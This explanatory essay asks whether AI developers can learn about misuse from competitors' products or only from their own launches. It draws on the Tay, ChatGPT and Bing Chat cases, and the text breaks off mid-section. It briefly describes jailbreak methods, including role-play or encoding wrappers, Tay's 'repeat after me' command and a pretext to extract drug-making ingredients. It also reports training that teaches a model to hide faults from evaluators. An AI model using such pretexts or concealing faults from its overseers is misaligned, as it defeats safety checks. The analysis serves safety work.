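# Can AI developers learn about misuse by watching similar systems, or only from their own users?

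## What does a developer need to know, and where can it learn it?

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion app, a chatbot that talks with users as a friend, a partner or a character from a story. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write plausible replies to what people type. Other companies' chatbots have been open to the public for years. Replika and Character.AI offer much the same service, while OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants that people use mostly for work, writing and questions.

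Before anyone signs up, the company wants to know how people will misuse the app and how the app will fail. It can read what is publicly known about the older products. Or it can launch, perhaps to a small group first, and learn from its own users as it goes. Developers call this iterative deployment.

Misuse here means using an AI system for a purpose that its developer forbids or that harms others. A failure mode is a recurring way a system behaves badly, whether or not a user meant it to. Someone who gets a companion character to write sexual scenes about a real classmate is misusing the app. If the character keeps urging lonely users to drop their friends, that is a failure mode, and the users did nothing wrong. Both often occur in one conversation, when a person asks for something forbidden and the model supplies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as described by ASIS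 International, an association of security professionals, similarly distinguishes risks from misuse, where someone intends harm, from risks from malfunctions.

### Public evidence and own-deployment evidence

Much of the record on older products is public. Journalists publish reports, such as the transcript of a chatbot insulting a customer, and users post about their own experiences. Fabes (2026) recounts in *Me and My Bot* how Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users posted many messages of grief on Reddit, moderators put up suicide-prevention resources, and within weeks the company began to restore the feature. Developers of later companion apps could learn from those posts, without harming their own users, that removing a feature can hurt people too.

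Outside testers might send three hundred harmful requests to a product and publish how many it answered. Incident databases collect individual cases, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes WildChat, a published collection of conversations. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Some companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services. Others publish counts of ordinary use, as in Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025).

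A company starts to get own-deployment evidence once people use its app. It can count from the conversation logs how many chats turned sexual last week. It also has flagged accounts, such as one that asked for the same forbidden scene forty times, complaints, such as an email from a worried parent, and ratings, such as a thumbs-down on a reply that went too far. All of this evidence comes from people who have already encountered whatever problems the app had.

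### Which misuses exist, how often they occur, whether safeguards hold

A developer wants to learn three things about misuse and failure, and a source that is excellent for one can be nearly useless for another. The first is which kinds exist. The second is their prevalence, meaning the share of conversations or users each one involves. The third is whether the developer's own safeguards work: the training that teaches the model to refuse, the filters on its replies, and the rules for closing accounts.

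An early case from OpenAI shows why developers should treat what kinds of misuse exist and how common each kind is as separate questions. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company first prepared for risks such as misleading political content. It then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had anticipated other kinds but not how common they would be. A good list of known misuses would have helped with the kinds it had not anticipated, but for those already on its own list, OpenAI lacked an estimate of how often they would occur.

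The existence of a use is the easiest of the three to establish from outside, because one clear case is enough. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analysed 2,468 user-written descriptions of Character.AI characters, along with Reddit posts, and found two prevalent uses: intimate or romantic role-play, and the exploration of stories in fictional settings. Our company could have put both on its list without having any users of its own.

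Prevalence is harder to learn. Fabes collected 5,504 Reddit posts from eight companion-app communities and used three language models to sort them. Of the 970 posts that dealt mainly with the writer's own relationship with a bot, 8% were about sexual content. This figure doesn't measure the share of sexual conversations in the apps, because people choose what to tell an audience. Fabes describes posting about a relationship as a social act, not a direct view of private experience. His search terms also favoured the language of attachment.

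A developer has to examine its own safeguards. Part of this work is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Testers will try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. They may borrow these from public reports about other models, in the hope that the attacks transfer, meaning that they also work on the developer's model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes two measurements that are easy to confuse. A safety evaluation checks whether the system gives a violating answer to a plain hazardous request. A jailbreak evaluation checks whether its behaviour gets worse after the tester has reworked the same request with an attack, for example by wrapping it in role-play or encoding it. A model that handles the plain request well can still do badly on the disguised version.

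### The request mix and the chance of failure

A short formula connects all this. Sort the requests that a product receives into kinds, and call a kind *x*. Then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

where *P(x)* is the share of requests that are of kind *x*, and *f(x)* is the chance that the model fails on a request of that kind. The full set of shares is the product's prompt distribution. A plain request and its jailbroken version count as separate kinds, because *f* differs between them.

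*P* depends on the users and the product: who signs up, what the advertising promised, and what the interface encourages them to type. *f* depends on the model and its safeguards. It has to be a probability because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same two quantities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*: a distribution of queries and, for each query, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They point out that even prompts the model nearly always refuses can produce harmful answers if someone repeats them often enough.

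Two products with equally good safeguards can have very different overall failure rates. Suppose each product writes something its developer forbids in response to 2% of requests for sexual role-play. If such requests make up 0.1% of the total on a general assistant, it fails this way on 0.001 × 0.02 of all requests, or 2 per 100,000. If they make up 10% on a companion app, it fails on 200 per 100,000, a hundred times as often.

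The shares in this example are invented, but measured shares differ at least as much. Anthropic has counted Claude conversations. For ChatGPT, the main source is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and United Nations University quotes its figure for role-play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different models. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 4,664 chat sessions from 237 volunteers who use Character.AI.

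| Service | Kind of use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Romantic or sexual role-play | under 0.1% of conversations | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT | Games or role-play | 0.4% of messages | United Nations University |
| Open-weight models on OpenRouter | Role-play of all sorts | about 52% of tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Character.AI | Romantic and intimacy role-play | 68.0% of donated sessions | Zhang and colleagues |

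The rows measure slightly different things. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text, so a long role-play session counts for more on OpenRouter than a short question. (Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download.) Zhang's volunteers may not resemble other users, and a session counts if the theme appears anywhere in it. Anthropic removed conversations about writing stories or fictional dialogue, then kept only role-play with at least four messages from the user, which lowers its figure. Even so, differences in counting would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large. The 10% for the companion app in the example looks cautious, if anything.

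However, *P* may depend partly on *f*, because people stop making requests that a system refuses and go to systems that allow them. Anthropic attributes the low figure for Claude partly to the model's training, which discourages such role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, suggest that role-players favour open-weight models because those models often have weaker content filters. A company that bases its forecast on a competitor's request mix and then ships much looser safeguards should therefore expect its own mix to differ.

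A comparable system is another product whose model, users and features are similar enough for its failures to be informative. The closer its *P* and *f* are to the developer's own, the more informative it is, though one can be close when the other is not. Our company might rent the same model that powers a general assistant and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred if it borrowed the assistant's failure rate. Even *f* can differ between products that use the same model, because their instructions, tools and filters differ. Williams and colleagues, who forecast the behaviour of OpenAI's models before release, found that their largest errors came from mismatches between the test environment and the live product, and that changes in what users asked mattered less.

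A failure rate alone is also ambiguous. Two hundred failures per 100,000 requests could mean that 10% of requests are risky and the model fails on 2% of them, or that 40% are risky and it fails on 0.5%. The two cases need different remedies, but an outsider who sees only the total can't tell them apart. The kinds of request are also coarse. "Sexual role-play" above included both a tame romance and a scene about a real, named person, which a model may handle very differently. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chance of failure, so requests to two products can have the same label but carry different risks.

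### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of not seeing it in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So it takes about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Likewise, after 3,000 conversations without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

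A rate like that produces many failures on the largest services. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University, so one failure in 100,000 messages would mean more than 25,000 failures a day. Jones and colleagues make the same point about beta tests, which are small trial releases before a launch. They note that a model can look safe in the trial and fail in public, even if both groups of users ask for the same things.

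Real rates vary widely. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled, GPT-5.4 Thinking produced disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7. By the 3/*p* rule, a developer would need about 2,700 replies to be fairly sure of seeing the sexual content at least once, and about 81,000 for the unsafe self-harm help.

The companion app, with 200 failures per 100,000 requests, will probably see its first failure within 1,500 requests, while the general assistant needs 150,000 to be as likely to see one. The assistant's developer may well learn of the problem sooner from companion apps than from its own logs. Once it knows what to look for, it can have testers send only sexual role-play requests, and at a failure chance of 2%, about 150 of them should be enough to produce a failure. Hearing about a kind of misuse from elsewhere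 can therefore make *f* easy to measure, although testers don't phrase things as users do. The developer still won't know how many users will ask.

The 3/*p* rule is optimistic in two ways. It treats conversations as independent, but a single determined user may try the same thing all night, and a trick posted on a forum can make a rare request common within a day. It also assumes that the developer recognises the failure the first time it appears. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for spotting new types of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably catch a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then expect to catch types with a prevalence of roughly 0.003% or more. At that prevalence, the sample would contain about 20 cases, so their standard requires closer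 to 20/*p* conversations. Something that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

In another way the rule is too pessimistic, because a developer doesn't have to wait for failures. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, including queries that have not yet done so, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample harmful answers from it, and reweight them to estimate how often the real model would give them. This takes far fewer samples than querying the real model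 repeatedly. Both methods improve the estimate of *f* for requests the developer already has. Neither can estimate *P*, and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as users' future queries.

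## Why do developers say they must launch to learn, and could they watch others instead?

Even with better testing, developers don't know what mix of requests users will send, and those who defend iterative deployment start from that gap. OpenAI set out the main version of their case in a 2022 post that looked back on nearly two years of offering GPT-3 to outsiders. In June 2020 the company had opened an API, an interface through which other firms and researchers could build on its models. OpenAI wrote that deploying the models had taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

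### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3's users

OpenAI first designed its usage rules and detection tools around dangers that research had pointed to, such as influence operations (organised campaigns to sway opinion by deception) and malware written with Codex, its programming model. It later found medical spam and racist role-play, which fitted neither category.

As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It later ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

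Real use also exposed weaknesses in the standard tests. Academic test sets often contained prompts written in a different style from users' prompts, and they left out some types of output, such as erotica, that OpenAI had linked to misuse. So the company built its own classifiers, programs that sort text by content, for erotica, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and then used them to clean the training data of later models. It had been less thorough about toxic text in GPT-3's training data because it had thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product.

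All of this is OpenAI's account of its own work, and it doesn't break down the hundreds of cases by type. But in much of it OpenAI admits that it had prepared for the wrong things, and a company has little reason to invent such admissions.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The practice is older than GPT-3. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or post abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI published four versions over nine months: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote more reliably, so the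 company hoped to learn from each size before releasing the next.

OpenAI had no conversation logs from GPT-2 because people ran the published models on their own machines. Instead, it watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also gave four outside institutions access to the larger models to study questions such as how extremists might use GPT-2 and how easily its text fooled readers. Apart from that partner research, OpenAI relied on public evidence that an outsider could also have collected.

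The company found people discussing misuse on the forums but found no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by May, and participants showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues warned that forums would not reveal what skilled groups such as state agencies were doing.

The 2019 report also recorded some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls had manipulated into posting offensive tweets, after which Microsoft promised to think harder about misuse. OpenAI had therefore documented both spam and offensive output before it gave anyone access to GPT-3. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 report, also co-wrote the 2022 post, which lists both among the misuses that had not featured prominently in the first risk assessments for GPT-3. The company had learned from watching that such misuses could happen, but not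 how much weight to give them.

A developer can learn from a staged release only if each stage lasts long enough to study. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The company first let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights (the trained parameters) later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, while proper research on social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

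OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage, who had left the company by then, rejected this account. He said the release foreshadowed iterative deployment, because OpenAI put the model out in steps and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In his view, the new account makes caution look foolish unless someone can prove an imminent danger.

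### Did the users have to be OpenAI's own?

OpenAI's experience supports the claim that developers learn things from real use that they miss in research. But the 2022 post contains no evidence on whether the use has to be the developer's own. OpenAI compared deployment with research alone, and its own careful deployment with a more hands-off kind, but it did not compare launching with closely studying someone else's launch.

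OpenAI could hardly have learned about misuse by watching others in 2020. Outsiders had built games, chatbots and writing aids on GPT-2, and some had connected it to Reddit and Discord, but nobody else was running a general service around a model like GPT-3. OpenAI had to run its own service to get a record of how people misused one. A company that launches a companion app in 2026 can study years of problems at other companies.

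OpenAI also assumes in the post that lessons carry over, since it published the post hoping to help other developers. In a footnote, the company says it mainly has in mind developers who also offer models through an API, and to some extent those who build their own apps or publish their models, which is a rough judgement about which systems are comparable. In another footnote, it says it isn't telling everyone to do the same, and that it can be valuable for different developers to take different paths.

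Some kinds of lessons from the post carry over to other developers better than others. A developer with no users can learn from it to expect medical spam. The finding about length caps carries over less well. It gives other developers reason to doubt their own caps, but their customers and rules may differ, so they would need a trial to be sure. The post includes no figure for how common medical spam is.

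OpenAI has more recently made a broader case for deployment. Its 2025 statement gives three reasons: to learn about safety and misuse, to let society adapt gradually, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Watching a competitor can replace a launch only for the first of these. A company may be justified in launching for the other two reasons, but it can't then base its case on a need to learn.

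The word "deployment" also covers very different amounts of exposure, and some of its lessons have not required a launch to everyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss, but OpenAI had not released the model to the public. OpenAI also learned about the GPT-3 length caps from a pilot, and it says it explored long-form writing with a small number of customers.

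Small trials do have a weakness. A trial with OpenAI's employees can show how a model behaves when it gets stuck on a long programming job, but not how often strangers will ask it to write medical spam.

### Anthropic let someone else go first

Anthropic could have launched before ChatGPT but chose not to. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, reasoning that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

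Anthropic said in 2023 that it waited because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating new ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was blunter in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in 2026. He said the company had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Neither account mentions watching ChatGPT's users. The case shows that a developer with a working product can wait, and roughly what it gives up by waiting, but not that waiting taught Anthropic anything about misuse.

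Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that theory isn't enough. In the same 2023 statement, it argues that safety research needs constant contact with real systems, and that problems are easy to miss without it. But most of the evidence it had in mind came from training and testing models, and it spent most of a year studying Claude without a public launch.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the delay differently. It examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable through costly signals, which are statements or actions that hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. On CSET's account, Anthropic showed by waiting for a similarly capable product to come out that it was willing to avoid the rushed corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Anthropic lost business over time as a result. Amodei says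 the decision was very expensive and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

It is much less clear what the delay achieved. Amodei claims only that "probably the world gained a few months". Some people in online discussions of AI safety doubt even that, because they suspect that word of Claude had reached OpenAI and helped to prompt ChatGPT, though the person who suggested this gave it a probability of only about 30%. Others reply that rumours about an unreleased model cause far less excitement than a public product, and that OpenAI alone decided to launch ChatGPT. Nobody can test what would have happened if Claude had launched earlier, so Amodei's estimate remains a guess by someone with a stake in the answer.

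### Who pays to go first?

Anthropic could wait until a comparable product was available because OpenAI launched one. If every developer waited, there would be no product to watch. A small example with invented numbers shows when every developer would wait.

Two developers have similar products ready. A launch by either one would produce evidence about misuse that is worth 4 to each of them. Going first costs 6, in embarrassing failures, bad press and hurried repairs. Early sales bring in either 0 or 5, and if both developers launch at once they split the sales. Each then ends up with the following:

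| What a developer does | If the other waits | If the other launches |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 4 |
| Launches, early sales worth 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Launches, early sales worth 5 | 3 | 0.5 |

When early sales are worth nothing, a developer that launches loses 2 whatever the other does, so both wait and neither learns anything. A single launch would have left them better off by 2 in total, because the developer that launched would lose 2 and the one that watched would gain 4. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each developer hopes to benefit from evidence that the other produces.

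Early sales of 5 change the outcome, because a developer that launches alone now gets 4 − 6 + 5 = 3, which is better than the 0 it gets if both wait. Once one has launched, the other does better by watching (4) than by launching too (0.5), so exactly one goes first. Any early sales above 2 have the same effect.

The example assumes that a watcher learns as much as the developer it watches. Suppose it learns only half as much, so that watching is worth 2. With early sales of 5, launching first is worth 3 and launching second is worth 2, so each developer would now rather go first. The less outsiders learn from a competitor's launch, the more a developer gains by launching first rather than second.

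The chatbot market looks much more like the version with sales. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that Anthropic, which launched a few months after ChatGPT, spent about three years catching up. When Anthropic weakened its safety commitments in early 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as The Next Web reports. In such a market, some developer will launch for the money, and that launch will produce public evidence whether or not anyone wanted to learn from it. A developer therefore can't say that nobody would have learned anything without its launch, though it can still say that it needs its own users to learn what outsiders can't see.

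### The comparison with new drugs

The example also leaves out the users, who bear much of the harm from a bad launch. Suppose 5 of the 6 falls on them. The developer then loses only 1, so if the other developer waits, it comes out 3 ahead even without early sales. It would willingly launch first, and the free-rider problem would disappear because users were bearing most of the loss.

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objected to iterative deployment on similar grounds in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He argued that nobody would take a drug company seriously if it proposed to deal with a drug's known safety problems by releasing the drug gradually. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it, and they test it on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi wants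 AI companies to run controlled trials with informed volunteers too, and to bear the burden of proof. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

The best reply draws on Mizrahi's own description of drug testing, in which trials proceed in phases and a further phase after approval studies the drug in a larger population over a longer time. Drug researchers also expect real use to reveal what earlier tests missed. On this reading, the comparison supports iterative deployment, as long as the early phases take place. OpenAI can point out that it tested GPT-3's successors before release, started with private betas and limited how much each customer could generate.

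The comparison with drugs is also weakened because a drug trial measures what a drug does to people who take it as directed, while chatbot misuse comes from people who ignore the directions. Spammers are unlikely to join a study and send spam while researchers watch. A trial with volunteers could reveal many failure modes, such as a companion character that makes lonely people lonelier, but it would reveal little about how common deliberate misuse is.

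But the reply justifies something much more limited than an ordinary product launch. Private betas are small, but their users aren't necessarily informed volunteers, and no outside body decides whether a developer may move on to the next phase. Some victims of misuse, such as a classmate depicted in someone else's sexual role-play, never use the product and so can't consent. And if a competitor's users have already suffered a particular harm, a developer that lets its own users suffer it too can't claim to be running an experiment, because the result is already known.

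### When no comparable model exists

A developer whose model is far more capable than any public one has no comparable system to watch. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in internal documents as the most capable model it had developed. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but decided that the model's skill at cyberattacks made a broad release irresponsible. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before others had models as strong.

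OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Critics had made much the same complaint about GPT-2. But a few months after Altman's remark, OpenAI released its own GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, following pressure from the US government over security, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports. OpenAI's 2025 statement had already listed limiting release to trusted users as one option for models whose risks outweigh their benefits.

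A restricted release is a compromise between launching and waiting, and it provides only part of the evidence. Security engineers at a partner company can find out what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. Because these engineers are defenders, their requests reveal little about what criminals would ask for or how often.

Evidence from the developer's own earlier products has the same problem. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. After a big jump in capability, the company's old logs and everyone else's experience are therefore less useful, and the company has to rely more on tests and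 small trials of the new model.

Few developers are in that position. The companion company from the earlier example will probably rent a model that thousands of other products already use. But it can still be the first in some other respect, such as having characters that phone users at night. Competitors' records would then not show what people do with that feature, even if many of those competitors use the same model.

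### Failures that trial and error can't fix

Neither approach works for some failures. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that disasters in which AI kills everyone will mostly happen where this process fails. His reasons for expecting it to fail also apply to smaller harms.

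The loop breaks if the developer can't see the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, similarly fixes some faults and teaches the model to hide others. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that it appeared to the person judging it to be grasping the ball.

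It also fails if nobody asks the right question. In another of his examples, someone uses an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing whether the generator produced power would never have led them to ask.

It also fails when harm is slow to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did to people, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

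A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing. In practice, the commenter argued, a method like human feedback may fix some problems and hide others, and it could still make the difference between success and failure if the task is not too hard. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain, so researchers should work on the rest. That answer only covers what researchers should do, so the objection still holds for an ordinary developer, most of whose problems are visible and need fixing.

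For the most extreme risks, critics say that a company should not run the experiment at all. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that nobody has a scientific duty to run a test that is likely to kill everyone. The author also reads OpenAI as implying that only companies building advanced models can produce meaningful evidence about safety. OpenAI's wording is milder. It says that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and that it also tests models before release. But the main point doesn't depend on this reading, because people can learn from a failure only if they can still act on the lesson afterwards.

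For hidden problems, a competitor's record may be no better than a developer's own. If every company trains its models on user ratings, all of them may miss the same flattering answers. Older products are more useful for learning about slow harms. If a companion app makes some people more isolated over three years, a company that launched last month can't find that in its logs, but Replika has been in use long enough for such an effect to appear.

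## What did the early chatbot launches show?

In three of the best-known early chatbot launches, the developer had already run a similar product. Microsoft had a popular chatbot in China when it released Tay in 2016. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in its search engine since late 2020 when it launched Bing Chat in February 2023. These launches can therefore serve as case studies of how far evidence from one product carries over to the next.

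### Tay and the users of Twitter

Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American girl and learned from the people who talked to it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft had reason to be confident, because it had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since late 2014. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some 40 million people used XiaoIce. According to Santa Clara University, people often turned to it when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, and told it they loved it. Microsoft hoped for similar success with Americans aged 18 to 24. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the company also ran user studies, stress-tested Tay and built in filters.

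In a coordinated attack, a group of Twitter users got Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours. In one method, anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay could make it post whatever text came next (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

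Microsoft had a very precise failure rate from XiaoIce, but for the wrong *P* in the earlier formula. Wikipedia cites a report that XiaoIce had held more than 40 million conversations "apparently without major incident". (Lee's 40 million were people, so there may have been many more conversations.) By the 3/*p* rule, Microsoft could then be 95% confident that major incidents occurred in fewer than about 1 in 13 million conversations. But that limit holds only for the requests that XiaoIce's users sent. If almost none of them tried to make the bot say something vile, their conversations contained almost no information about *f* for such requests.

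Twitter users made those requests at once, and *f* was probably close to 1 for "repeat after me". Even if only 1 in 10,000 conversations with Tay had involved that request, and Tay was otherwise as safe as XiaoIce, it would still have failed more than a thousand times as often as the limit allowed.

The formula also treats *f* as fixed, but it wasn't fixed for Tay. The bot learned from its conversations, so hostile messages could change how it answered later ones. eWeek describes Tay as parroting users at first and then producing offensive remarks of its own.

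Public evidence could have corrected Microsoft's guess about *P*. Motherboard pointed out that Twitter was already known for abusive language, which Microsoft could have learned from how people there treated one another, without any chatbot having to fail first. Microsoft also had plenty of evidence from its own deployment of XiaoIce, but, as Motherboard noted, XiaoIce's users had never treated it the way Tay's users treated Tay.

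Lee concluded that a developer can't fully predict how people will misuse such a system "without learning from mistakes". That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't excuse this mistake, because testers who expected hostile users could have found a command that makes a bot repeat anything. In Microsoft's defence, testers have an enormous number of phrases to try, and this one looks obvious mainly to people who already know it worked.

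Microsoft later replaced Tay with another bot, Zo. Fortune (2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" because it convinced Microsoft that the company had to solve such problems before making similar mistakes again. Other developers could learn from Tay without having a similar failure themselves. OpenAI cited Tay in 2019, yet xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts on the same platform in 2025.

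### ChatGPT and the problems OpenAI already knew about

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", saying it wanted users' feedback to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. In interviews a few months later for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four of the people who built it described what they had known before the release and what had surprised them.

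OpenAI already knew a lot about the model before it launched ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on conversations and on people's ratings of answers, and developers had been using the same basic models through the API for almost a year. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team didn't think of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and was "safe enough".

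OpenAI still had its staff and outside groups try to break the model, and it gave trusted users early access. The testers found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said the biggest worry was that the model made things up. The team went ahead once its limited tests suggested ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than other models.

OpenAI was therefore in a much better position to judge *f* than Microsoft had been with Tay. Its evidence about *P* was weaker because it came from developers, their customers and a limited group of testers. OpenAI had never pitched the earlier models to the general public.

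The number of users was the biggest surprise. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people used it within five days. Agarwal said that the model's popularity turned problems the company already knew about into critical ones.

Users published jailbreaks within about a day of launch. In one example, someone claimed to own a chemical factory and asked which ingredients to protect from thieves who wanted to make methamphetamine. The news roundup *Bing Unbound* recounts that OpenAI added filters and users quickly got around those too.

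Most of the evidence is against the conclusion, drawn by some observers, that OpenAI had nobody creative enough to break its own system. OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and people didn't need much skill to make it do so. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the company had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible. Interviews after the event are weak evidence of what people expected, but the warning dates from launch day.

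OpenAI was less prepared for some of the subjects people raised. Schulman said he had underestimated how much they would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT", and that the team might have reduced the problem with better decisions about training data. The surprise was about *P*, because testers could have found politically biased answers before the launch, but they couldn't have told OpenAI how many people would look for them or how much those people would care.

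Other developers could see some of what OpenAI learned after the launch. Agarwal said that the team spent the following weeks going through the worst examples people had found. According to Leike, some had gone viral on Twitter, and people had quietly reported others to the company. OpenAI added the jailbreaks to its training and test data and had one chatbot attack another to generate more. A competitor could have collected the viral examples on the same day as OpenAI, but it couldn't have read the private reports or counted how many users asked about politics.

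One commenter in an online discussion of the launch suspected that OpenAI exaggerated how much it learned from letting the public break its models, and that the exaggeration helped it justify releasing them faster. The interviews support this for jailbreaks, which OpenAI already knew about, but not for politics. Leike said it was very hard to anticipate what the real safety problems would be once a system was in use.

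### Bing Chat and long conversations

Bing Chat combined a newer OpenAI model, an early version of GPT-4, with Microsoft's search engine. By the time Microsoft opened it to a limited group of users in February 2023, the company could draw on Tay, two months of ChatGPT and its own trials of earlier Bing chatbots. It could also draw on Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers. Meta had released Galactica in November 2022 and taken it down after it produced, among other things, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

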